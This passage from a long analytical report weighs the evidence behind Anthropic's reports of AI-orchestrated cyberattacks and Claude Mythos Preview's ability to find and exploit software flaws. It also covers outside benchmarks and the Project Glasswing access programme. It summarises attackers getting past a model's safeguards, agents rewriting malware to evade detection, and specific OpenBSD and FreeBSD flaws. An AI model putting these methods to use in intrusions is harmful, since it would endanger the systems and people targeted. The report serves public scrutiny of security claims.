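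LeCun had interests of his own, since his employer, Meta, had published the parameters of its Llama models and restrictions on open-weight models would have affected it directly. The Decoder reported that he was preparing to leave Meta at the time, and he left at the end of 2025. His new company, AMI Labs, is also committed to open source and raised €1 billion in a single day, according to TechCentral.ie. His consistency since 2023 suggests that he did not invent the argument for the occasion, but we can't infer from it how much his position influenced him, because he worked for Meta in both 2023 and 2025.

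LeCun was predicting a harmful rule but could not yet point to one, so this was not regulatory capture in the strict sense. Anthropic's report called for better detection, more information sharing between companies, and continued investment in safeguards. It did not propose a law or ask for limits on open-weight models. Murphy's reaction shows that the report could increase demand for regulation, but a senator's appeal is several steps away from a law, let alone a law against open models.

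The case also complicates the claim that closed models are safer, because the attackers used a closed model and got past its safeguards. A supporter of restrictions could answer that Anthropic at least noticed the attackers and banned their accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done. The report may therefore help the argument against open models, whether or not Anthropic intended it to.

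### What Congress added

The House Committee on Homeland Security took up the report within two weeks. Its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) announced a hearing for 17 December and described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a more cautious label than Anthropic's "AI-orchestrated". But the committee's letter to Anthropic based its account of the campaign on the company's own report.

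Anthropic's witness was Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. In a disclosure form for the House Committee on Homeland Security, he called the campaign "CCP-sponsored", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, the subcommittees focused on Anthropic's report during the hearing. All this gave the account more political weight, but neither a letter based on the report nor a witness employed by Anthropic independently confirms it.

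Axios reported that Graham asked lawmakers for "good and quick and sensitive channels" through which companies could share information about AI threats with the government and one another. Google's witness, Royal Hansen, pushed for more security standards across the industry. Graham's request is consistent with Anthropic's decision to share the indicators privately, and it would not burden publishers of open-weight models. It therefore offers little support for LeCun's prediction, although the laws Anthropic has backed elsewhere need to be judged separately.

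### Later attacks that used AI

There was already reason in 2025 to think such a campaign was feasible. Researchers at New York University had built a similar framework around a public version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Anthropic's account was new because it described a government's hackers using the method successfully against real targets.

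Anthropic has since published much more evidence of criminal use. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it can't show what share of all attackers use AI or how many of the attacks succeeded.

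The company's next major report on misuse, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September 2026 and covered cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic wrote that the method it had documented in November 2025 "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". Several of the cases resemble the earlier campaign, and some had worse consequences:

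- A Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic considered the group consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, as CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) explains.

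- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money for not publishing it, broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

- Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. One of their automated systems searched network equipment for flaws and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

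- A single French-speaking activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. This is a better success rate than Anthropic reported for GTG-1002, although the targets may have been easier.

Some of these attackers used publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI instead of building their own. This weakens the objection that people had to do the hardest part of the 2025 operation. In the invented example above, the 400 hours of preparation would shrink to the time needed to download and set up the framework.

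Anthropic was more careful in its claims about autonomy this time. It wrote that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them, and that a person had directed every step of several of the most serious breaches. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, which is much the same point Beaumont had made about the 2025 campaign. Anthropic responds that AI has reduced the cost of familiar attacks, making it worthwhile to target victims who were once not worth the trouble.

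The September report also met some of the demands that Easterly and others had made. It listed indicators for several operations, and WDBO reported that it included snippets of malicious code and prompts. It also referred to outside work, including a July 2026 Microsoft report on the technique the Russian-speaking group used to attack hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report supports that part of the account but does not by itself establish how much of the operation AI carried out. The National (2026) quoted an X user who repeated the old complaint, writing that Anthropic was again saying things "that cannot be verified".

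Later evidence makes Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 plausible but does not confirm it. The new cases involve other attackers and victims, and most were reported by Anthropic itself. The intrusions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own test agents carried out in 2026 are better evidence that AI can break into real systems with little human direction, but they don't show who attacked thirty organisations in September 2025. When Anthropic discussed cyberattacks in 2026, it mentioned the earlier campaign only briefly and called it "suspected state-sponsored", without repeating the high confidence it had expressed the year before. This may just be looser wording. Stronger confirmation would have to come from a victim or from one of the organisations that received the private indicators.

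## Claude Mythos Preview: what was claimed and what outsiders found

Anthropic's next major warning was easier to check, because it concerned flaws in other people's software. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it said could find and exploit vulnerabilities far better than earlier models. It gave only selected organisations access, through Project Glasswing. Two governments and several groups of researchers then tested the model, and maintainers of the affected programs could judge the reports they received.

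### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's announcement described "a leap in these cyber skills", meaning both finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, quotes the announcement in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and warns against conflating the two skills.

Anthropic gave the details the same day in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The post reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. It also reported "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities" that Anthropic was still disclosing to software makers. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had reportedly asked the model for an exploit overnight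 and found a working one the next morning. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

The team put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. The team then ran many copies of the model at once, each concentrating on a different file and able to run the program to test suspected flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

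Carlini and colleagues described a few of the results in full. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD did not check one of the numbers in a message that acknowledges network traffic. An attacker could choose a number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the system would treat the number as both too low and too high. It then tried to write to memory that did not exist, and crashed. The attacker could crash the machine repeatedly but could not take control of it. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and all thousand runs together cost just under $20,000.

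A more serious flaw, 17 years old, was in FreeBSD, another operating system. As with the missing length check in the earlier hospital booking example, the system accepted up to 400 bytes of data where it had room for only 96. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker on the internet complete control of the server, with no human help after the initial request. The attack was too long for the available space, so the model split it across six messages. However, several of the usual protections happened not to apply to this part of FreeBSD. Another company had also used Claude Opus 4.6, an older and publicly available model, to exploit the same flaw with human guidance.

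The post also reported that Mythos Preview could not turn any of the remotely triggerable flaws it found in the Linux kernel into a working remote exploit, even after several thousand scans. Its only successful kernel attacks required the attacker to already have an account on the machine. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that every earlier automated test and human review had missed, but Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

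Anthropic's claim of thousands of vulnerabilities rested mostly on findings it did not describe, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic's confidence in the model's other findings came from this sample. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

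For some undisclosed flaws and exploits, Anthropic published a hash, a short string that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Readers can then compare its hash with the published one to confirm that the company already had the document in April. Until then, the hash is weak evidence because, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, the file behind it could be empty.

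### How many of the findings were real

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not given false-positive rates, which show how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. In comments published by the institute, she also noted that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools. She said that withholding the model made the company look responsible while preventing experts from validating its claims.

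Her complaint about false positives was mostly fair in April. The 198 reviews measured agreement about severity, and Carlini and colleagues did not say how many reports the contractors had rejected as wrong. They had a partial answer for flaws that corrupt memory, which make up most of their examples. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program misuses its memory, and using it, they had encountered no false positives in FFmpeg. No such tool exists for logical errors, such as a login page that lets in someone without a password, and they conceded that they could not validate those reports as reliably.

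Anthropic published better figures in May. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in a set of open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 of those (62.4% of the total checked) were of high or critical severity. Anthropic estimated from these rates that the model had found nearly 3,900 real vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

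This answers Khlaaf's question for the reports that people checked, but it also shows that the model overrated severity more than the April sample had suggested. Of the 1,587 real flaws that the model rated high or critical, reviewers gave about 31% a lower rating. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, described the larger totals as "Mythos grading Mythos" and pointed out that people had checked only 28% of the findings rated high or critical.

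Anthropic's estimate could be too high if the reviewers began with the most promising reports, which is plausible because Carlini and colleagues had said they sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first. But "thousands" would still be accurate unless the unchecked reports were much worse than the checked ones. The reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, so another 906 among the 4,450 unchecked reports would bring the total to 2,000. About 20% of the unchecked reports would have to be real and serious, compared with the 62% of checked reports that were.

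In an earlier post, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, flyingpenguin complained that the 244-page system card contains no count of zero-days, list of registered flaws or false-positive rate. This is a reasonable criticism of the card as a scientific document, but it doesn't show that the claimed count was false, because the card refers readers to the technical post for the results on real software.

Maintainers are better judges of the findings than the security firms, which were also working on Anthropic's project. A maintainer who patches a flaw has normally accepted that it exists. But by 22 May, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, maintainers were confirmed to have patched only 97 of the 1,596 findings Anthropic had disclosed to them. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's ledger. The ledger contained more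 withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, so VulnCheck doubted the 91.4% true-positive rate that Anthropic was by then claiming.

VulnCheck's comparison casts doubt on the rate but does not refute it. A duplicate report usually describes a real flaw that someone else has already found, so it counts against the model's originality but not its accuracy. A report withdrawn because the flaw was imaginary would be more damaging. The number of fixes also depends on how fast people can review reports and write patches.

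The least favourable assessment came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl. According to VulnCheck, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw, and one was a real vulnerability, which Epoch AI reports was of low severity. Stenberg wrote that he saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test, because it is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Five reports are also too few to estimate an error rate for other software. Still, Stenberg's unfavourable comparison with earlier tools is close to the kind Khlaaf had asked for.

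Mozilla had a much better experience. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which it patched in Firefox 150, released in April. Mozilla was a partner of Anthropic's, but it had little reason to invent hundreds of flaws in its own product, and it had to write the fixes. According to Epoch AI's summary, Mozilla judged that the model was as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of flaw.

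Critics noticed that the official security advisory for Firefox 150 credited Claude with only three CVEs, or entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities (Expert Insights, *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The counts of 271 and three can both be right, because browser makers often register a batch of bugs they found internally as a single entry. The 271 figure therefore counts repairs rather than separately registered flaws, and it does not show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used.

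Firefox also allows a rough comparison with the older model. Anthropic had previously used Opus 4.6 to search the browser and sent Mozilla 112 bugs, all of which proved to be real. Mythos Preview then found 271 more in a later version. This suggests it could find flaws Opus 4.6 had missed, though the comparison would be much more informative if Mozilla and Anthropic had spent the same amount on each search.

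### The Firefox exploit test

A different Firefox result has caused more confusion. It comes from a test of exploiting flaws, not finding them. Anthropic gave its models 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and asked them to turn these into exploits. The models attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages, in a test environment without the browser's process sandbox, which normally confines an attacker who has compromised the engine. Each model made five attempts at each group, 250 in all. An attempt earned full marks for running the attacker's code and half marks for a controlled crash, which gives the attacker partial control.

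The system card reports that almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from, so Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs. The card presents the results as charts. *Section 3* is a third-party summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter and transcribes those charts. The partial-control figures in this table are the figures for any success minus those for full control.

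| Mythos Preview's result | All crashes included | Two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Partial control only | 11.6% | 80.8% |
| Any success | 84.0% | 85.2% |

The technical post's figures match the first column. Carlini and colleagues counted 181 working exploits and 29 cases of partial control, or 72.4% and 11.6% of 250.

The critics' figure of below 5% is correct for full control but not for every kind of success, since the model still gained partial control in most attempts. The 181 exploits were still much less impressive than they sounded. Most were repeated attacks on the same two bugs, and the model exploited only four different bugs in total, though an attacker may need only one. Someone who read that the model "developed working exploits 181 times" could easily have imagined 181 different ways into Firefox, and the post, unlike the card, did not mention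 the two bugs.

After Anthropic removed the two bugs, the overall success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, rose from 4.4% to 12.0%. Mythos Preview's overall rate was 85.2%. A related claim, that Sonnet outperformed Mythos Preview once the bugs were removed, mistakes Sonnet's improvement on its own earlier result for a lead over Mythos Preview. Anthropic's explanation for the improvement, based on a few transcripts, is that Sonnet had wasted its attempts on the two most promising bugs, which it couldn't exploit, and explored others more thoroughly when they were gone.

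### Tests by governments and universities

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview using capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

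Each exercise tests a particular skill, whereas a real intrusion requires many steps in sequence. AISI had therefore built a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must take over a company's network in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

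The network had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had network access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial part. In other outside tests described in Anthropic's system card, an early version of the model failed to find a new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox.

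Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well, finishing The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% in AISI's updated comparison of expert-level exercises, a difference within the margin of error. The security expert Bruce Schneier highlighted these results in Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) and noted that the OpenAI model was generally available.

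Ten attempts are too few to tell which of two models this close is better. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for a model that finishes 3 out of 10 attempts, and about 3% to 56% for one that finishes 2. AISI's exercises also do not measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in a large program, despite the title of Schneier's post. Even if the two models were equally good, this would show that the ability was less exclusive than the announcement implied, not that Anthropic had overstated what Mythos Preview could do.

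Epoch AI says the models also looked so similar because some of the early tests used a version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development, which was weaker than the version Anthropic gave to its partners. A newer version that AISI tested in May finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI adds that many of the tests first used to compare the models were too easy to reveal differences between them.

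Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, designed a harder test at Carnegie Mellon University. They collected 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and gave each model the flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixed it. As in Anthropic's Firefox test, the models did not have to find the flaw. Each model had up to 300 turns to exploit it. V8 ran with its own defences switched on, but without the sandbox that surrounds it in a real browser.

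Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 measurable achievements. The easiest is making V8 run the faulty code. Harder ones include crashing V8, then reading and changing memory, and the hardest is running any code the attacker chooses. A program checks each achievement automatically. For example, it tests whether a model can read memory by placing a random number there and checking whether the model returns it. The model can't pass just by claiming success, and no other AI model has to judge its work.

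In the main version of the test, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities to run its own code, while none of eight publicly available models did so with any. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when Lee and Brumley let it use OpenAI's programming tool. The Decoder later reported scores from a version with occasional hints, in which Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 and GPT-5.5 on two. Lee and Brumley had access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement and published full transcripts only for the public models, so outsiders could not examine Mythos Preview's attempts in the same way.

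The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, rebuilt ExploitBench with its own software. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the achievements available across the 41 vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%. The achievements include easy ones, such as reaching the faulty code, so these percentages are not how often each model broke into V8. CAISI tested both models without the classifiers that restrict their public versions.

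ExploitGym, a larger test, contains 898 vulnerabilities from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. *ExploitGym* reports 157 working exploits for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, a narrower gap than in the smaller test. Some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. The test's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of the 898 allow an attacker to run code.

| Test | What the model must do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
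|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, expert exercises | Break into small systems | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Take over a simulated network | 3 of 10 (newer version: 6 of 10) | 2 of 10 |
| CAISI, CTF Archive | Break into small systems | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8 | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| *ExploitGym* | Exploit known flaws in varied software | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 |

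GPT-5.5's lead on CAISI's capture-the-flag exercises is small enough to be due to chance, but Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is more than ten times the statistical uncertainty. Epoch AI's review, which combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, also put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview has a range of 3 to 13 months, so the size of the jump is much less certain than its existence.

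Other developers caught up on the easier range by the summer. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, two of them more often than Mythos Preview had in its first test. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its parameters, finished it in one of ten attempts. These results make it very unlikely that AISI's original finding was a fluke, and they support Anthropic's prediction that similar abilities would soon be more widely available.

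### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

The strongest challenge to Anthropic's claim about finding vulnerabilities came from the startup AISLE. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used as examples. If a cheap model that anyone can download could have found those flaws, releasing Mythos Preview would add much less risk, at least in this respect.

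Epoch AI does not say in its summary whether AISLE isolated the relevant code before giving it to the models, which matters because recognising a flaw in a short passage is far easier than finding it in a whole program. Whoever selects the passage has already done much of the searching. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, depends on a missing check, a faulty way of comparing numbers and a list that becomes empty at the wrong moment. Any model given just those lines has a good chance of noticing that they don't work together.

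False alarms make the difference larger. Suppose a program has 10,000 short functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A small model flags the flawed function but also 5% of the sound ones. It gets a perfect score if a tester shows it only the flawed function, but if it reads the whole program, it produces about 500 false alarms along with the one correct report, and someone has to check them all. A test on isolated code can reveal this problem only if it includes plenty of sound code.

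The challenge is still partly valid. Anthropic also divided its searches, giving each copy of Mythos Preview a different file to focus on, so someone could build a system that feeds a small model one function after another. Schneier linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that he described as just as good, though it needed more help from its user. A system built on a small model would also need a good way to discard false alarms. Mythos Preview can often do this by writing an exploit, since taking over the program proves the flaw is real. Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, noted that it produced few false positives.

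Anthropic itself had said that older models were good at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 had found high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. They advised organisations without access to Mythos Preview to start using public models, and claimed only that Mythos Preview found more flaws and more serious ones.

The available evidence cannot show how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations registered 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, and nobody has published a comparison at equal cost.

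### Which parts of the claim held

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The best reply is that people outside Anthropic confirmed the model's advance in exploitation (turning flaws into complete attacks), using tests the company had not designed. Epoch AI, which took the accusation seriously, concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". Anthropic itself later emphasised the advance in exploitation. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to exploit flaws had worried them more than its ability to find flaws.

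Marcus's charge is more persuasive against the impression that Mythos Preview could find flaws no other model could. Stenberg's experience with curl and the lack of any comparison at equal cost both count against that impression. The claim of "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities is probably true, even though Anthropic made it when people had reviewed only 198 reports. Khlaaf was right that the company should have published error rates with it. Henry Ajder, commenting on the announcement, considered the claims substantial and rejected the idea that they were security theatre, and the later figures mostly support him.

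The claim about "every major operating system and every major web browser" is harder to assess. Anthropic published details for OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux, and Mozilla vouched for the results in Firefox. For the other systems and browsers, Anthropic offered only its own assertion and a few hashes in the April post. A handful of confirmed examples can't establish a claim about every major system and browser.

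None of these tests examined Anthropic's claim that engineers without security training could wake up to a working exploit. Specialists designed the exercises, chose the targets and in some cases supplied the flaw. A faster tool would help criminals who already know how to break into systems, but many more people would become dangerous if the model could do the whole job for a beginner. Anthropic's anecdote was still the only public evidence that it could.

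## Project Glasswing: who got access and whether defenders gained

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix its flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Nobody could measure whether delaying GPT-2's release had protected anyone. There are better records of software flaws, because companies register the ones they disclose and security firms list the ones attackers use. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (Mosk, 2026) used those records to compare companies that had the model with companies that did not.

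### Terms and membership

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them in the announcement. Members could use the model to search their own software and open-source programs. Many of the partners had already been doing so for several weeks.

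Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to the security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits are less generous than their face value suggests, because they pay for Anthropic's own service and let potential customers try it. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

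On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, few of which were in the original group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the new members, but Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* mentions reports that Samsung, Okta, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were taking part.

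Anthropic released a public version with safeguards in June and then widened access to the restricted version. In August, it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On 6 October, it announced that Glasswing's members would move into its Cyber Verification Program, which lets vetted security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions.

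Two days later Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches qualifying open-source projects for flaws if their maintainers sign up. The model sends its reports directly to them without human review. This removes one cause of delay but leaves maintainers to sort out the false alarms.

### Who chose, and who had to wait

Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia, so firms such as Huawei and Kaspersky could not join. In April, Anthropic also refused a request from a member of a Chinese think tank, according to The New York Times. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products did not get the model either. Some European banks also did not get it, and the French developer Mistral AI began building its own model in response.

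These exclusions mattered more because governments took the warning seriously. Within days of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model. The Bank of Canada summoned the country's major lenders. The Governor of the Bank of England said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", as quoted by Mosk. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

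In the first days, officials had little information beyond Anthropic's own account, because AISI did not publish its tests until 13 April. Their alarm was therefore weak evidence that the danger was real. However, every bank without the model learned from it that its regulator thought the matter urgent.

Several critics objected that a private company was deciding whom to protect. Brett Goldstein argued in The New York Times that the model put individuals and small teams at a disadvantage. The blog Tech Jacks Solutions asked who governs a coalition whose members compete with one another. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control imposed by a company rather than a government. Anthropic had partly conceded the point at the launch, when it wrote that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. Six months later it was moving the members into its own programme,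 although it said it was working with the US government on further expansion.

Some evidence supports the commercial version of this complaint, the gatekeeping charge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sell access to the model through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, while competing security firms such as Fortinet and SentinelOne were not. When Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to ordinary businesses in August, they had to subscribe to its Claude Enterprise plan to run the scans. Anthropic says that a customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches cannot direct the model to write an exploit. This is a good security reason for the arrangement, even if the arrangement also sells subscriptions.

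Other facts fit the charge less well. Google, which develops competing models, got access on the first day. The credits covered much of the early use. Hospitals and water companies also got access, though two months later than the technology companies. Starting with the largest software makers is easy to justify apart from Anthropic's interests, because everyone who installs their updates benefits. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts dismissed such limited releases as marketing, while most agreed that AI hacking had reached a dangerous point.

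Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that a few unauthorized users in a private Discord channel had also gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. They reportedly used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with contractors.

Every new member gives attackers another possible route to the model. Mosk's study assumes that attackers did not have it. A handful of unauthorised users does not refute that assumption, but if they could get access, a foreign intelligence service might have too.

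### What companies disclosed

The number of serious vulnerabilities that companies disclosed rose sharply after April. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the announcement. Epoch AI (2026) later put June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500, roughly five times the old record. OpenAI had begun a similar effort by then and public models were improving too, so the totals can't show how much of the rise was due to Glasswing. Measuring Glasswing's effect would require a comparison with companies that did not have the model.

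Mosk collected all 176,384 vulnerabilities added to the public CVE register between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database. He assigned each to the firms whose products it affected. The firms with access were the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May.

Mosk's main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, among them Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic's terms excluded them throughout the study, so none could have joined. He used a second group of 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, but ended that comparison in May because some of them may have joined in the June expansion.

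The method is called difference-in-differences. It compares how much the members' disclosures grew with how much the other group's grew over the same months. Mosk's equation is, in words,

log(1 + flaws disclosed) = the firm's usual level + the month's general level + β × access.

The usual level accounts for Microsoft always disclosing more than Tenda, and the general level accounts for months in which everyone disclosed more. β is the extra growth among firms with the model, which Mosk estimated at 0.784. Since the equation uses logarithms, their disclosures rose by a factor of e^0.784, or about 2.2, relative to the Chinese firms. Before the launch, the average member had disclosed 29 flaws a month, and the estimate corresponds to about 36 more.

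Adding nine Russian firms did not change the result, but this is a weak check because they contributed only ten flaws. In a more useful check, Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

The comparison could also mislead if China had begun suppressing disclosures in April. Chinese law already requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may tell organisations abroad. A stricter policy would have made the Glasswing firms look better even if the model had not helped them. Mosk found no sign of a stricter policy. Chinese companies went from registering 46 flaws a month themselves to 62, and foreign and independent registrars continued to publish flaws in Chinese products.

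The members' extra disclosures included many serious flaws. Disclosures of flaws that could do the most damage rose by about 150%, and disclosures of those that an attacker could exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled. Members also disclosed many more flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may read a file.

The median time between reserving a number in the register and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22. It should have grown if companies had been clearing a backlog of unpublished reports.

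Mosk found no evidence that more reports slowed down repairs. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and records when it reported each flaw and when the maker fixed it. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users. Both measures leave out flaws that companies had found but neither repaired nor disclosed.

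### How much of the rise to credit to Mythos Preview

Measured against the firms from outside China, the increase is about 40% instead of 120%. This is partly because the 40% covers only April and May, when the members' lead over the Chinese firms was also well below its later level.

The comparison group may also contain firms that had the model, which would make the 40% too low. Anthropic did not name the 40 or so additional organisations it admitted at the launch, and its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that Cloudflare, one of Mosk's 26 firms, was already using Mythos Preview. Cloudflare registers so few flaws that it hardly affects the average. Oracle would matter much more, since its disclosures rose from 28 a month to 67 in April and May, but the update does not make clear whether Oracle had access.

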